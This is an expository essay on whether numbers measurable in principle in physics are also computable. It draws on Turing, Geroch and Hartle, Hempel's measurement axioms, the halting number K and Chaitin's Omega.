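# Measurable but Not Computable: Whether What Observation Can Determine an Algorithm Can Also Compute

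## What does it mean for a number to be computable?

The digits of a constant of nature might encode the answers to questions that no computer program can answer. Someone who could measure that constant to any accuracy could then learn those answers by experiment.

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic that took shape in the 1930s, studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. Logicians have proved that some well-defined problems have no such solution. Many of the numbers physicists use, however, come from measurement. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, first written in 1986 for John Wheeler's 75th birthday, the physicists Geroch and Hartle (2018) compared the computable numbers with those an experiment can determine and asked whether the two coincide in physical theories. A similar question arises about people, since one can argue that a person's preferences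 must be computable because an observer can learn them by watching what the person chooses. Both questions depend on the technical meaning of "computable", which differs from the everyday one.

### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) introduced the standard model of such a machine. A Turing machine has an endless paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal conditions. Its condition and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. A table of what it does in each case describes the machine completely. Turing's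 first example uses four conditions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.

Turing argued that this simple machine can carry out anything we would call a calculation. He started from a person working with a pencil on squared paper. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, and can use only finitely many kinds of symbol, because among infinitely many some would differ too little to tell apart. Turing thought the same held for the person's states of mind. If one breaks the work into small enough steps, the machine can do each one. He conceded that such arguments ultimately rest on intuition, but he also had other evidence. The logician Alonzo Church had proposed a definition that looked quite different, and Turing sketched a proof that the two definitions apply to the same sequences. Geroch and Hartle make a similar point about programming languages. Basic can solve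 any problem that Pascal can, because one can write a program in Basic that imitates Pascal. They use "Church's thesis" for the further claim that no language a physical computer could run can solve problems that the ordinary ones cannot.

Turing also showed how to turn the table of any machine into a single whole number, so that all machines can be placed in one numbered list. He described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. One program can therefore be the input to another, and the next proof relies on this.

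The theory sets no limit on time or memory. A run may take longer than the age of the universe and still count, as long as it ends. The memory must start out blank, however, because otherwise someone could have stored the answer there in advance.

### The halting theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop. Running it can settle the question only if it does stop, because a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one.

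The halting problem is the task of determining, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. No program can do this. Geroch and Hartle give the usual proof, which starts by assuming that such a program exists.

1. Suppose that there is a program X which decides the matter. X takes two inputs, the text of a program and a string of characters for that program to work on. It always stops, having printed "halts" or "does not halt", and it is always right.
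2. Use X to build a new program D, which takes one input. D passes its input to X twice, once as the program and once as the string. In this way D obtains X's verdict on what happens when a program receives its own text as input.
3. D then does the opposite of the verdict. If X printed "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If X printed "does not halt", D stops.
4. D is a program, so it has a text. Run D with that text as its input.
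5. If this run stops, X must have printed "does not halt", and X was wrong. If the run never stops, X must have printed "halts", and X was wrong again.

Either outcome contradicts the assumption that X is always right, so there is no such X. Improving X does not help, because every candidate yields a D of its own on which it fails. (Turing's own proof dealt with a close relative, the problem of telling whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.)

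The theorem does not identify any particular program whose halting can never be determined. Geroch and Hartle imagine an employee who is given a program and an input and must work out whether the run stops. The first cases are easy. Then a hard one takes a month and yields a new method, which settles the next few cases but eventually fails on another. The job never becomes routine. It would if the employer sent only programs written in a sufficiently limited language. If the language only has instructions to read an input, print and halt, its programs cannot loop, and a program in an ordinary language can decide every case by checking whether the text contains a "halt". The obstacle appears when the deciding program is written in the same language as the programs it checks.

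### Computable numbers

A real number is any point on the number line, including points whose decimals never end and never repeat. A computable number is a real number for which a single program, given any allowed error, prints a fraction within that error of the number and stops. The output is a fraction because one can write a fraction down in full. Émile Borel gave nearly this definition in 1912 (Avigad and Brattka, *Computability and analysis*, 2012), though nobody could yet say exactly what counted as a method for obtaining the fraction.

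Pi is computable. It equals 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...), and the error after any number of terms is smaller than the first term left out. Two hundred terms are enough for an error below one hundredth, and two million for an error below one millionth. A program can calculate how many terms it needs, add them up, print the result and stop. Convergence alone would not be enough, because the program also needs a way to determine when to stop. Turing used the same series for pi and showed that e and all real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients are also computable. Geroch and Hartle remark that any number one is likely to think of offhand is computable.

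In 1936 Turing defined computable numbers by their digits, but in a 1937 correction he used approximations instead. Avigad and Brattka explain that he switched because no single program can convert approximations into digits in every case, even though both definitions cover the same numbers. Suppose the approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. Its first binary digit is 0 if the number is slightly below one half and 1 if it is slightly above, and a program reading the approximations may run forever without determining which. Yet for each particular number, some program does print the digits. If the number has a finite binary expansion, the program can contain it, and otherwise close enough approximations determine every digit. It is easy to overlook the difference between having a program for each number and having one program that works for all of them.

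Most real numbers are not computable. Programs form a numbered list and each computes at most one number, so the computable numbers can also be listed, but Georg Cantor showed that no list contains all the real numbers. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, gives an argument based on length. In a list of the computable numbers between 0 and 1, the first can be covered by an interval of length ε/2, the second by one of length ε/4, the third by one of length ε/8, and so on. The intervals have total length ε, which can be as small as one likes. So the computable numbers have total length zero, and a point picked at random between 0 and 1 is uncomputable with probability one. Chaitin concludes that the real numbers themselves are suspect, in physics as well as in mathematics, but this argument alone does not establish that. It shows that uncomputable numbers are abundant, but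 does not produce one or give any reason to expect one in nature.

Turing described a particular uncomputable number. He took a list of the computable numbers and defined a new number whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth number on the list. The new number differs from every number listed, so it is not computable. No program can carry out this definition, although it reads like a program, because the program would have to produce the list. To do that, it would have to separate the machines that print digits forever from those that get stuck, which Turing proved no machine can do. The list still exists, so the new number is clearly defined even though no program computes it. Uncomputable numbers may also arise without anyone constructing them on purpose. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram conjectures that many long-run properties of cellular automata (grids of cells that change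 colour step by step under a fixed rule) are uncomputable, such as the eventual average share of black cells.

### Single questions and infinite families

Computability is a property of infinite families of questions. Any single yes-or-no question has a program that answers it. Geroch and Hartle use the example of Fermat's conjecture that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The conjecture was still open when they wrote in 1986; Andrew Wiles completed his proof in the 1990s. Suppose one program prints "true" and stops, and another prints "false" and stops. One of them gives the right answer, so a program that correctly answers the question already existed in 1986, although nobody knew which of the two it was.

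The definition requires only that some program give the right output. It doesn't matter how anyone would find that program, or whether its author had a good reason for writing it. Geroch and Hartle doubt that anyone can make precise the demand that a program work the answer out rather than just print it. The difficulty is that a program that searches through proofs for ten years and then prints "true" has the same output as one that prints it at once.

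The same holds for any finite list of questions. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. One of these sets is correct, and a program can store it as a lookup table and read it out. So there is a program that correctly reports which of the first thousand programs halt, and another that does so for the first trillion. The halting theorem rules out a single program that works for the whole infinite list. Likewise, a program can store and print the first million digits of any real number, computable or not. Changing finitely many digits of a number never changes whether it is computable.

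An infinite family can also turn out to be easy to compute. Geroch and Hartle's second question about Fermat's equation is whether there is a program which, for any exponent n of 3 or more, prints "yes" if the equation has a solution and "no" if it has none, and then stops. Searching through all combinations would not work, because the search never stops when there is no solution. Nobody had such a program in 1986, but one would exist if the conjecture was true, since it could always print "no". One would also exist if the conjecture failed for only finitely many exponents, since a lookup table could hold the exceptions. The family could have been uncomputable only if there were infinitely many exceptions. Wiles later proved the conjecture, so the program that always prints "no" is correct.

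So "uncomputable" does not mean "unknowable". Turing observed that, for all anyone knew, one could calculate any chosen number of digits of his own uncomputable sequence, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, each further advance would need an essentially new method. The employee who judges programs faces the same problem.

Any infinite list of yes-or-no questions gives rise to a number whose nth digit is 1 if the answer to the nth question is yes and 0 if it is no. Borel described a number of this kind in 1927. In Chaitin's account, its digits are the answers to every yes-or-no question that can be asked in French. Borel regarded the number as a fantasy with no claim to exist, and the list includes questions that have no answer. The halting number K, whose digits record which programs halt, is built the same way, but every question on its list has a definite answer.

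### A number that only looks uncomputable

A definition that mentions the halting problem does not by itself make a number uncomputable. Geroch and Hartle give an instructive example. Number all pairs of a program and an input, and let L(n) be the number of steps that the nth run takes before it stops. Then let

M = Σ 3⁻ⁿ / L(n), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, ...,

and leave out the term for any run that never stops. The obvious way to calculate M is to find each L(n) and add up the terms. This must fail, because a program that could find every L(n), or report that there is none, would solve the halting problem.

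M is still computable. An algorithm can find it to within one hundredth by running the first ten programs for 1,000 steps each, adding the terms for those that have stopped, and ignoring the rest. The terms after the tenth add up to at most half of 3⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1/100,000. If the nth program is one of the first ten and stops after step 1,000, its term is less than 3⁻ⁿ/1,000, so all such terms together come to less than 1/2,000. The total error is therefore far below one hundredth. For a smaller allowed error, the algorithm uses more terms and runs each program for longer, and it can calculate in advance how many terms and steps are enough.

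The method works because a program that runs for a very long time before halting adds almost nothing to M, much like a program that never halts, so the method doesn't have to tell the two apart, which no program can always do. In K, by contrast, a program that halts after 10¹⁷ steps changes its digit from 0 to 1 just as one that halts immediately does. Computability is a property of the number, not of its description, so a number with a forbidding definition may still be computable. To prove that a number is uncomputable, one has to show that a program for computing it would solve a problem that no program can solve.

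### Limits and oracles

Programs can approach some uncomputable numbers without ever certifying their results. In the case of the halting problem, a program can print "runs forever" as its first guess about a run, then carry out the run and change the guess to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right in every case, but while it remains "runs forever", nobody can tell whether it is final. A quantity is computable in the limit if a program produces guesses for it that are eventually right, though the program never signals when. For a real number, the program prints an endless sequence of fractions that converge to the number, with no indication of how close any of them is.

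Ernst Specker published an example in 1949, which Avigad and Brattka present in modern terms. All programs run side by side, a few more steps of each at a time, and 2⁻ⁿ is added to a running total whenever program n halts. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit, which is computable in the limit by construction but not computable. If a program could supply the limit to any accuracy, one could wait until the total was within less than 2⁻ⁿ of it. If program n had not halted by then, it never would, because halting would push the total past the limit. That would decide the halting problem. The difficulty is that a program with a low number may halt after an enormous run, making the total jump long after it seemed to have settled. Geroch and Hartle observe that a number one program approaches from below in this way would be computable if a second program approached it from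 above, because one could run both until the gap between them was smaller than the allowed error.

The other way to go beyond programs is to give them an oracle, a source they can consult for answers they may be unable to compute themselves. Turing introduced the idea in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He did not specify what an oracle is, except to say that "it cannot be a machine," as quoted in the biographical article *Alan Turing*. A number or problem is computable relative to X if a program that can look up the digits or answers of X can compute it. The program is still a finite list of instructions, and any run that stops has looked up only finitely many digits. If X is itself computable, the oracle does not extend what programs can compute, because a program could work out the digits without it. Every number, computable or not, is computable relative to itself,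 because a program can copy its digits from the oracle.

An oracle for the halting problem makes Specker's number and K computable, but it does not make everything computable. Programs that consult the oracle have their own halting problem, and the five-step proof applies to them unchanged. Geroch and Hartle reach the same result with an imaginary version of the programming language Fortran that can run through all the whole numbers and then continue. A program in this "super-Fortran" could decide whether any given ordinary program halts, but no super-Fortran program could do this for every super-Fortran program.

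The limit lemma shows that the two extensions are equivalent for yes-or-no problems: a problem is computable in the limit exactly when it is computable relative to the halting problem. Suppose first that a program solves the problem by revising its guesses. An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether the program will revise its guess after a given step, because a second program can run the first and halt if it finds a later revision. Checking each step in order therefore identifies a final guess, which the revising program cannot generally do by itself. Conversely, suppose a calculation uses the oracle. A program can replace the oracle's answers with provisional ones, assuming that each program runs forever until it is seen to halt, and restart the calculation with updated answers at every stage. The calculation needs only finitely many answers, all of which are eventually right,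 so its result eventually settles.

Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, notes that the oracle took up a tiny and obscure part of Turing's paper. Turing went to wartime codebreaking the same year and never returned to the oracle, and Emil Post developed the theory instead. Soare considers relative computability, rather than the plain Turing machine, the fundamental notion of the subject. He also thinks it better describes real computers, which take in outside data while they run. On this view, a computer connected to a measuring instrument computes relative to the instrument's readings.

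## What does it mean for a number to be measurable in principle?

A computer gains something from an instrument only if the readings determine a number that the computer could not have worked out alone. To recognize such cases, we need a definition of what readings can determine that is comparable with the definition of a computable number. Geroch and Hartle proposed one while studying whether physicists can always apply a theory by following an algorithm. They turned this into the question of whether all of the theory's measurable numbers are computable. Because they were concerned with final predictions, not intermediate quantities in a calculation, they gave "measurable" a somewhat narrower meaning than it has in a laboratory.

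### The definition

A number w is measurable if there is a finite set of instructions for an experiment that a technician, given any allowed error and plenty of unprepared raw materials, can follow to get a fraction within that error of w.

Each part of the definition of a measurable number has a counterpart in the definition of a computable number. The technician corresponds to the computer, the instructions to its program, and the raw materials to its memory, which is unlimited but starts out blank. The allowed error plays the same role in both. Geroch and Hartle admit that their notion is much less precise than computability. They suggest thinking of measurable numbers as those that could be computed by an analog computer, which works with continuously varying physical quantities instead of symbols.

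The instructions must be finite because an infinite list could contain the digits of w. Similarly, the book chapter *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* points out that a computer with an infinitely long program could "compute" any function. One set of instructions must also cover every allowed error. If it tells the technician how to measure something to the nearest millimetre, it must also tell them what to do when the allowed error is a thousand times smaller. The materials must be unprepared so that nobody can hide the answer in the apparatus.

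### Three measurements

Geroch and Hartle's first example is pi. The technician makes a metal disk on a lathe, measures its circumference and diameter, and divides one by the other. If the disk is a metre across and truly round, measuring both lengths to within 2 millimetres gives pi to within 0.01. Reducing the allowed error tenfold requires measurements about ten times as accurate.

The second example is the square root of e, about 1.65. The technician fires a projectile into a viscous fluid that slows it with a force proportional to its speed. Let v be the initial speed and d₂ the total distance that the projectile eventually covers. The distance still to go then shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e in every period of length d₂/v. If d₁ is the distance covered after half such a period, the remaining distance d₂ − d₁ equals d₂/√e, so d₂/(d₂ − d₁) is the square root of e. With a speed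 of 1 metre per second and a total distance of 1 metre, the projectile covers about 39 centimetres in the first half second. (In the printed recipe the technician reads d₁ when the projectile has slowed to half its initial speed. This appears to be a slip, since under this kind of drag the projectile is then exactly halfway and the ratio is 2.)

Geroch and Hartle reject using the same apparatus to measure e to the power K, where K is the halting number. The technician would have to read d₁ after a fraction K of the period instead of half of it, but K is not computable, so a technician who merely follows instructions could not do this. Such instructions would become acceptable if some other experiment supplied K, but then K would already be measurable.

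Their third example is the fine-structure constant α, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force between charged particles. Positronium, a short-lived atom made of an electron and its antiparticle, can decay into two photons, each with almost exactly the energy mc² of an electron at rest. The lowest-energy photon that can knock the electron out of an undisturbed hydrogen atom has an energy of about ½α²mc². Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, so dividing the wavelength of a positronium photon by that of the hydrogen photon gives α²/2. The technician doubles this ratio and takes the square root to get α.

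The two wavelengths are about 2.43 trillionths and 91.2 billionths of a metre, which gives roughly 1/137.07, but the accepted value is nearer 1/137.04. A technician who followed these instructions perfectly, with ever better instruments, would still converge on the wrong number, because the simple formula ignores the slight motion of the hydrogen nucleus and some smaller effects. Full instructions would include corrections from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles. These corrections involve other quantities that the technician would have to measure, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's.

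### What does not count

Suppose the technician measures the ratio of the lengths of two metal rods on a table. Geroch and Hartle do not accept that this shows the ratio is measurable. Someone could have cut the rods to any ratio, so if such cases counted, every number would be measurable and the term would be useless. They want measurable numbers to come from physical laws, not from initial conditions. The lathe in the first example is acceptable because the technician could build one from scratch.

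For the same reason, they exclude the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's but include the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. The first is an accident of how the solar system formed, and a technician starting from raw materials could not reproduce it. The second is the same in any sample of hydrogen. Whether a number counts as measurable depends on the physics, however. If a future theory implied that the proton-electron ratio differs from one region of the universe to another, that ratio would be more like the Earth-Moon ratio.

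Units raise the same problem, because a time in seconds is the ratio of that time to a standard second. If the standard is a fraction of the average solar day, every reported time depends on the Earth, which is a prepared object. If the standard is a fixed number of vibrations of a caesium atom, the technician can recreate it anywhere. Geroch and Hartle find it curious that most of these reproducible standards depend on quantum mechanics.

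### Measurable within a theory

Suppose the technician with the disk reports 3.1, then 3.14, then 3.142 as the allowed error shrinks. These readings fit pi, but they also fit every other number that rounds to the same values. Later readings might not even settle down, but start to drift once the measurements become fine enough. Any finite series of readings has this limitation. Geroch and Hartle conclude that someone with access to experiments but no physical theory could never show that a given number is measurable, or that a given set of instructions measures any number. Similarly, running a program for a few allowed errors does not show that it will work for all of them, and no general algorithm can check this.

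A theory can fill the gap by implying that the readings converge and what they converge to. For the disk, the theory is that metal is a continuous elastic solid in Euclidean space. Continuity implies that a finer measurement is always possible. Euclidean geometry implies that the ratio is pi for disks of every size, whereas in curved space it would vary with the disk's size. Real metal is made of atoms, so the theory is only approximately true, and measuring a real disk would at some point stop yielding further digits of pi. Calling a number measurable is therefore mainly a claim about a theory, and a claim about nature only to the extent that the theory is correct.

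"Measurable in principle" is a weaker description than it sounds. A number can be measurable in principle even if no one could obtain a hundred of its digits with real instruments. It can also be measurable even if one method of measuring it fails, because measurability, like computability, is a property of the number, not of a particular method.

### Every computable number is measurable

In the case of pi there is another method, which does not depend on metal being continuous. The technician can build a computer. Geroch and Hartle use this to prove that every computable number is measurable:

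1. Let w be a computable number, and take a program that computes it.
2. Write instructions for assembling a computer from raw materials, and add the text of the program. Both are finite.
3. Tell the technician to enter the allowed error, wait for the program to stop, and copy down the fraction that it prints.
4. The fraction is within the allowed error of w, so w is measurable.

The proof assumes that the theory allows people to build a reliable computer and extend its memory as needed, which a theory that described only frictionless pendulums might not. If the theory does allow this, the disk and the projectile are unnecessary, because programs can calculate both pi and the square root of e. But nobody has a program that is known to calculate the fine-structure constant to any desired accuracy.

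The converse question is whether every measurable number is computable. Geroch and Hartle argue that in the familiar theories of physics every measurable number whose value the theory specifies is computable, though they suspect quantum gravity might be an exception. Hartle (2018), in *Essays*, comments that uncomputable predictions would not change physics much, but that physicists would have to ask whether an algorithm for approximate computation exists.

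### Hempel's axioms

Philosophers of science already had a theory of measurement, which Carl Hempel published in 1952 and Rudolf Carnap elaborated in 1966. In *Computational Models of Measurement and Hempel's Axiomatization*, Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009) connected it with Geroch and Hartle's definition.

Hempel starts from comparisons. Put objects a and b on the two pans of a balance. If the pans stay level, the relation E holds between a and b. If a's pan rises, a stands in the relation L to b, meaning that it is lighter. E has to behave like sameness: it holds between every object and itself, it holds in both directions, and if it holds between a and b and between b and c, it holds between a and c. L has to behave like an ordering: if a is lighter than b and b is lighter than c, then a is lighter than c. L never holds where E does, and wherever E fails, L holds in one direction or the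 other. A measurement is then any assignment M of real numbers to objects that satisfies two axioms:

- If aEb, then M(a) = M(b).
- If aLb, then M(a) < M(b).

This theory assigns numbers to objects, so the length of a rod on a table counts as a measured quantity. Geroch and Hartle exclude the rod because they are classifying the numbers themselves, and a rod could have any length.

Beggs and colleagues model the experimenter as a Turing machine and the apparatus as its oracle. In their main example, the machine fires a particle of known mass at a resting particle of unknown mass. The fired particle bounces back if it is lighter and continues forward if it is heavier. The closer the two masses are, the more slowly it moves after the collision, and the longer the machine has to wait to see which way it went. If the masses are equal, the fired particle stops, but no finite wait can distinguish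 this from very slow motion, so the experiment can never establish that the masses are equal.

They add a waiting time t to both relations. L holds at time t if the experiment has shown by then that a is lighter than b, and E holds if there has been no answer yet. The second axiom still holds, but the first fails because the lack of an answer shows only that the masses are close. If every real difference in mass shows up after some finite time, considering all waiting times together recovers Hempel's original relations and axioms.

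The collision experiment also led them to dispute the claim that every computable number is measurable. Their machine finds an unknown mass between 0 and 1 by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. If the mass is exactly 3/8, which is clearly a computable number, the machine tests 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, and the third test never gives an answer.

This does not seem to refute Geroch and Hartle's proof. The trouble arises because the machine has to produce the binary digits of the mass one at a time, and no single program can turn approximations into digits in every case either. A technician who needs only approximations can test two masses, one third and two thirds of the way along the remaining range. At least one of them differs from the unknown mass by a sixth of the range or more, so testing it gives an answer within a time the technician can calculate in advance, and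 the range keeps shrinking. Geroch and Hartle also require only that some instructions lead to the number 3/8, and an instruction to write down "3/8" is enough. Beggs and colleagues acknowledge something like this second point when they note that Geroch and Hartle start from a number already known to be computable, while their own experimenter starts from an object and does not know whether its mass is computable.

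### Constants that a theory leaves open

Geroch and Hartle's claim about the familiar theories covers only the numbers that those theories specify. The fine-structure constant, α, is a free constant in quantum electrodynamics: the theory uses it but does not specify its value, so physicists have to measure it. Geroch and Hartle hold that the statement "α is computable" therefore has no meaning, because there is no mathematically specified number whose computability anyone could investigate. The statement would have a meaning if physicists reformulated the theory with 1/α set to an exact value, such as 137.036. The ratio of two energy levels of helium is an intermediate case. It has a definite value in a simplified theory with an infinitely heavy nucleus and no relativity, but a more realistic theory brings in α and a ratio of masses, neither of which has a specified value.

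They illustrate the point with a made-up theory in which a single quantity x changes at the rate 5(x² − t²) sin(xt) at time t. If x starts from a computable value, its value at any computable later time is also computable, because a program can follow the equation in small steps. If the 5 is replaced with K, some of the theory's measurable numbers are not computable. If it is replaced with an unspecified constant λ, the theory does not specify the later values of x, so there is nothing definite to compute.

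Many people would object that the fine-structure constant is a definite real number whatever any theory specifies, and so must be either computable or not. Standard usage in the science of measurement gives this view some support. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, in the entry *2.11 true quantity value* of its vocabulary, treats a fundamental constant as having a single true value, whereas the definitions of ordinary quantities are too incomplete to determine just one. But this is a convention about how to describe measurements, and the same entry mentions approaches that do without true values.

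Others doubt that physical quantities have infinitely many digits. Chaitin, in *How real are real numbers?*, points out that nobody had measured any physical quantity to more than about 15 digits, and sets out arguments that nature may be discrete. nLab's online reference page *computable physics* quotes Matthew Szudzik's argument that whole numbers are enough to represent observable quantities, because laboratory results always have finitely many digits. A constant that consisted only of such a finite record would be trivially computable. But a finite record does not determine the number that ever finer readings would approach, and Geroch and Hartle's definition is about that number.

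Geroch and Hartle's claim that the question has no meaning seems too strong. Within quantum electrodynamics, α is measurable whatever its value, because the same instructions work for every value. Whether α is computable depends on its value, which the theory does not determine. This is a good reason to say that the theory leaves the question open. But in calling α measurable, they already accept that the technician's readings approach one particular number, and that number is either computable or not, even if nobody can tell which.

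The disagreement matters less for applying the theory. Shipman (1999) notes in *Maths from physics* that physicists regard the measurable quantities of quantum electrodynamics as computable relative to α, although nobody has proved that the infinite sums involved converge. If they are, a program that can look up digits of α from measurements could calculate the other quantities. A later theory might also specify α, and Shipman (2006) argues in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond the Pure Mathematical* that nothing prevents such a theory from implying that α is a precisely defined but uncomputable number. Even Geroch and Hartle would then agree that the question has a meaning, and the answer would be that α is measurable but not computable.

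## How could a physical constant encode the halting problem?

A theory that specified the fine-structure constant as an uncomputable number would have to define that number somehow. The easiest one to work with is the halting number K, which Geroch and Hartle define as a sum. Put all programs in a numbered list, with any input that a program needs written into its text. Let aₙ be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. Then

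K = Σ aₙ 3⁻ⁿ = a₁/3 + a₂/9 + a₃/27 + ...

The sum converges to a number between 0 and 1/2 whose base-3 digits, all 0s and 1s, are the answers in order. Anyone who could calculate or measure K to any desired accuracy could read off the answer for any program on the list. A program that computed K would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

### Why base 3?

Chaitin uses binary digits in his own version of this number, but experiments yield approximations, and an approximation does not always determine a binary digit. Suppose a technician measures the binary version and gets a value very close to one half. The number might begin 0.1000, because the first program halts and the next twenty run forever, or 0.0111, because the reverse is true. These two numbers differ by less than a millionth, yet they correspond to opposite answers for all twenty-one programs.

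If the two patterns went on forever, they would represent the same number, just as 0.345999... and 0.346000... do. The digits for a full list of programs cannot end in either pattern, because infinitely many programs halt and infinitely many do not. Fine enough measurements would therefore always settle the digit eventually, but nobody could say beforehand how fine they would have to be.

In base 3, the unused digit 2 leaves a gap between the two cases. Suppose we already know the answers for the programs before the nth, and their terms add up to S. The terms after the nth add up to at most 3⁻ⁿ/2. So:

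- If program n runs forever, K lies between S and S + ½ × 3⁻ⁿ.
- If program n halts, K lies between S + 3⁻ⁿ and S + 1½ × 3⁻ⁿ.

The gap between these ranges is ½ × 3⁻ⁿ wide. An approximation whose error is less than half of that, or 3⁻ⁿ/4, always falls on the correct side of the midpoint, S + ¾ × 3⁻ⁿ. An error of at most 3⁻ⁿ⁻² (a ninth of 3⁻ⁿ) is therefore small enough. Geroch and Hartle use 3⁻ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly too large. With an error of up to a third of 3⁻ⁿ, a reading between S + ⅔ × 3⁻ⁿ and S + ⅚ × 3⁻ⁿ could come from either case. Their conclusion still holds, because a program that computed K could also approximate it to within the smaller error.

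An approximation accurate enough to determine the nth answer also determines all the earlier ones. To get the answers for the first 1,000 programs, a technician would need to know K with an error below 3⁻¹⁰⁰², or to about 478 decimal places.

### Reading five answers

Suppose the list starts with the five programs in the table below. Two of them involve perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. The first perfect number is 6 (1 + 2 + 3), and the next is 28. Chaitin uses the question of whether any perfect number is odd as an example of a very old unsolved problem.

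To tell whether each of the first five programs halts, we need a measurement error below 3⁻⁷, or about 0.00046. Suppose the technician reports 0.3712. We go through the programs in order, and for program n we compare what is left of the reading with ¾ × 3⁻ⁿ. If the remainder is larger, program n halts, and we subtract 3⁻ⁿ before moving on.

| n | What the program does | Remainder | Cut-off | Answer |
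|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints 7 and stops | 0.3712 | 0.2500 | Halts |
| 2 | Counts upwards without end | 0.0379 | 0.0833 | Runs forever |
| 3 | Searches for a perfect number above 6 | 0.0379 | 0.0278 | Halts |
| 4 | Searches for a positive cube that is the sum of two positive cubes | 0.0008 | 0.0093 | Runs forever |
| 5 | Searches for an odd perfect number | 0.0008 | 0.0031 | Runs forever |

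We could have worked out the first four answers without K. The fifth would be new, and it would mean that every perfect number is even. Running program 5 could never have shown this, because the program would keep searching forever if there were no odd perfect number to find. If the reading had been 0.3749 instead, the same steps would have shown that program 5 halts and that an odd perfect number exists. We could then have run the program to find the number, knowing that the search would eventually succeed.

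We would not have a proof in either case. Chaitin makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One can write a program that halts only if the hypothesis is false, so a single digit would settle whether it is true. Knowing that digit would not earn anyone the million-dollar prize for the problem, which requires a proof.

### Approaching K from below

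Although no program computes K, a program can approach it from below, as with Specker's number, so K is computable in the limit. Geroch and Hartle describe a program that runs the first ten programs for ten steps each and adds up 3⁻ⁿ for those that have halted. It then does the same with the first hundred programs and a hundred steps, then with a thousand of each, and so on.

In the example, program 1 enters the total in the first round and contributes 1/3. Program 3 has to test every number from 7 to 28, so it enters in a later round and raises the combined contribution of the first five programs to about 0.3704. That sum may never change again, or it may jump by 1/243 if program 5 finds an odd perfect number. The totals don't show which will happen, and a program earlier on the list that halted very late would cause a larger jump.

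Upper bounds for K come from proofs instead of from running programs. At the outset we know only that K is at most 1/2, its value if every program halted. Each time someone proves that some program n runs forever, the upper bound falls by 3⁻ⁿ. Proofs for programs 2 and 4 lower it to about 0.3765. K must then lie between 0.3704 and 0.3765, and program 5 accounts for two thirds of that range. No program can make the two bounds converge, because K would then be computable. Measuring K would give us a value guaranteed to be within a known distance of K, a guarantee that the program's totals lack.

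### Shorter encodings

K uses one digit for each program, but Chaitin shows that fewer are enough. To find out which programs in a finite list halt, we only need to know how many do. Suppose we know that exactly 612 of the first 1,000 programs halt. We can run all of them, one step of each at a time, until 612 have stopped. We then know that the other 388 will run forever.

The count is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it fits in ten bits (binary digits). A program can reconstruct all thousand answers from those ten bits, so the answers are far from independent. In general, the count for the first n programs takes about log₂ n bits, whereas K uses n digits.

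The count has fewer digits than K but takes longer to use. With K, each answer takes a comparison and perhaps a subtraction. With the count, we have to wait for the slowest program that halts, and no program can compute an upper bound on that wait for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem without the count, by running the first n programs for that long and concluding that any still running never halt. The count also has to be exactly right. If we were told 611 instead of 612, we would wrongly conclude that the last program to halt runs forever, and if we were told 613, we would wait forever ourselves. If the error in K is slightly larger than we can tolerate, it usually affects only the last few answers.

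A count covers only one finite list. Chaitin's Omega covers all programs in a single number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, where "randomly chosen" means that we toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. A particular program of five bits then comes up with probability 1/32, and in general

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. As *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) notes, the machine has to be "prefix-free", which means that no program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than 1. For example, imagine a toy machine that has only the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. If 0 and 110 halt and the other two do not, its halting probability is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. The value of Omega depends on the programming language, just as the digits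 of K depend on how we number the programs.

We can't read the answers directly from the digits of Omega, but we can extract them as with Specker's number, by waiting until a running total comes close enough. Suppose a technician measures Omega as 0.72, with an error of less than 1/32. Omega then lies between 0.68875 and 0.75125. This is enough to settle every program of up to four bits:

1. Run all programs side by side, starting new ones along the way. Whenever a program p halts, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total.
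2. Wait until the total exceeds 0.68875. This must happen eventually, because the total converges to Omega.
3. Conclude that any program of up to four bits that is still running will never halt. If it did, it would add at least 1/16, or 0.0625, and the total would exceed 0.75125. But the total can never exceed Omega.

By the same reasoning, a measurement with an error below 2⁻ᴺ/2 is enough to determine whether each program of up to N bits halts. Chaitin states the result in terms of digits, saying that the first N bits of Omega are enough to do this. Base 2 causes no difficulty because the method only compares totals and never has to decide whether a particular digit is 0 or 1.

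The first n bits of Omega are enough to determine which programs up to n bits long halt, but they cannot do much more. *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* (2009) shows that they cannot settle halting for all programs more than a fixed number of bits longer than n. According to *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017), the same limit holds, up to a constant, if the programs run on a different universal machine from the one that defines Omega.

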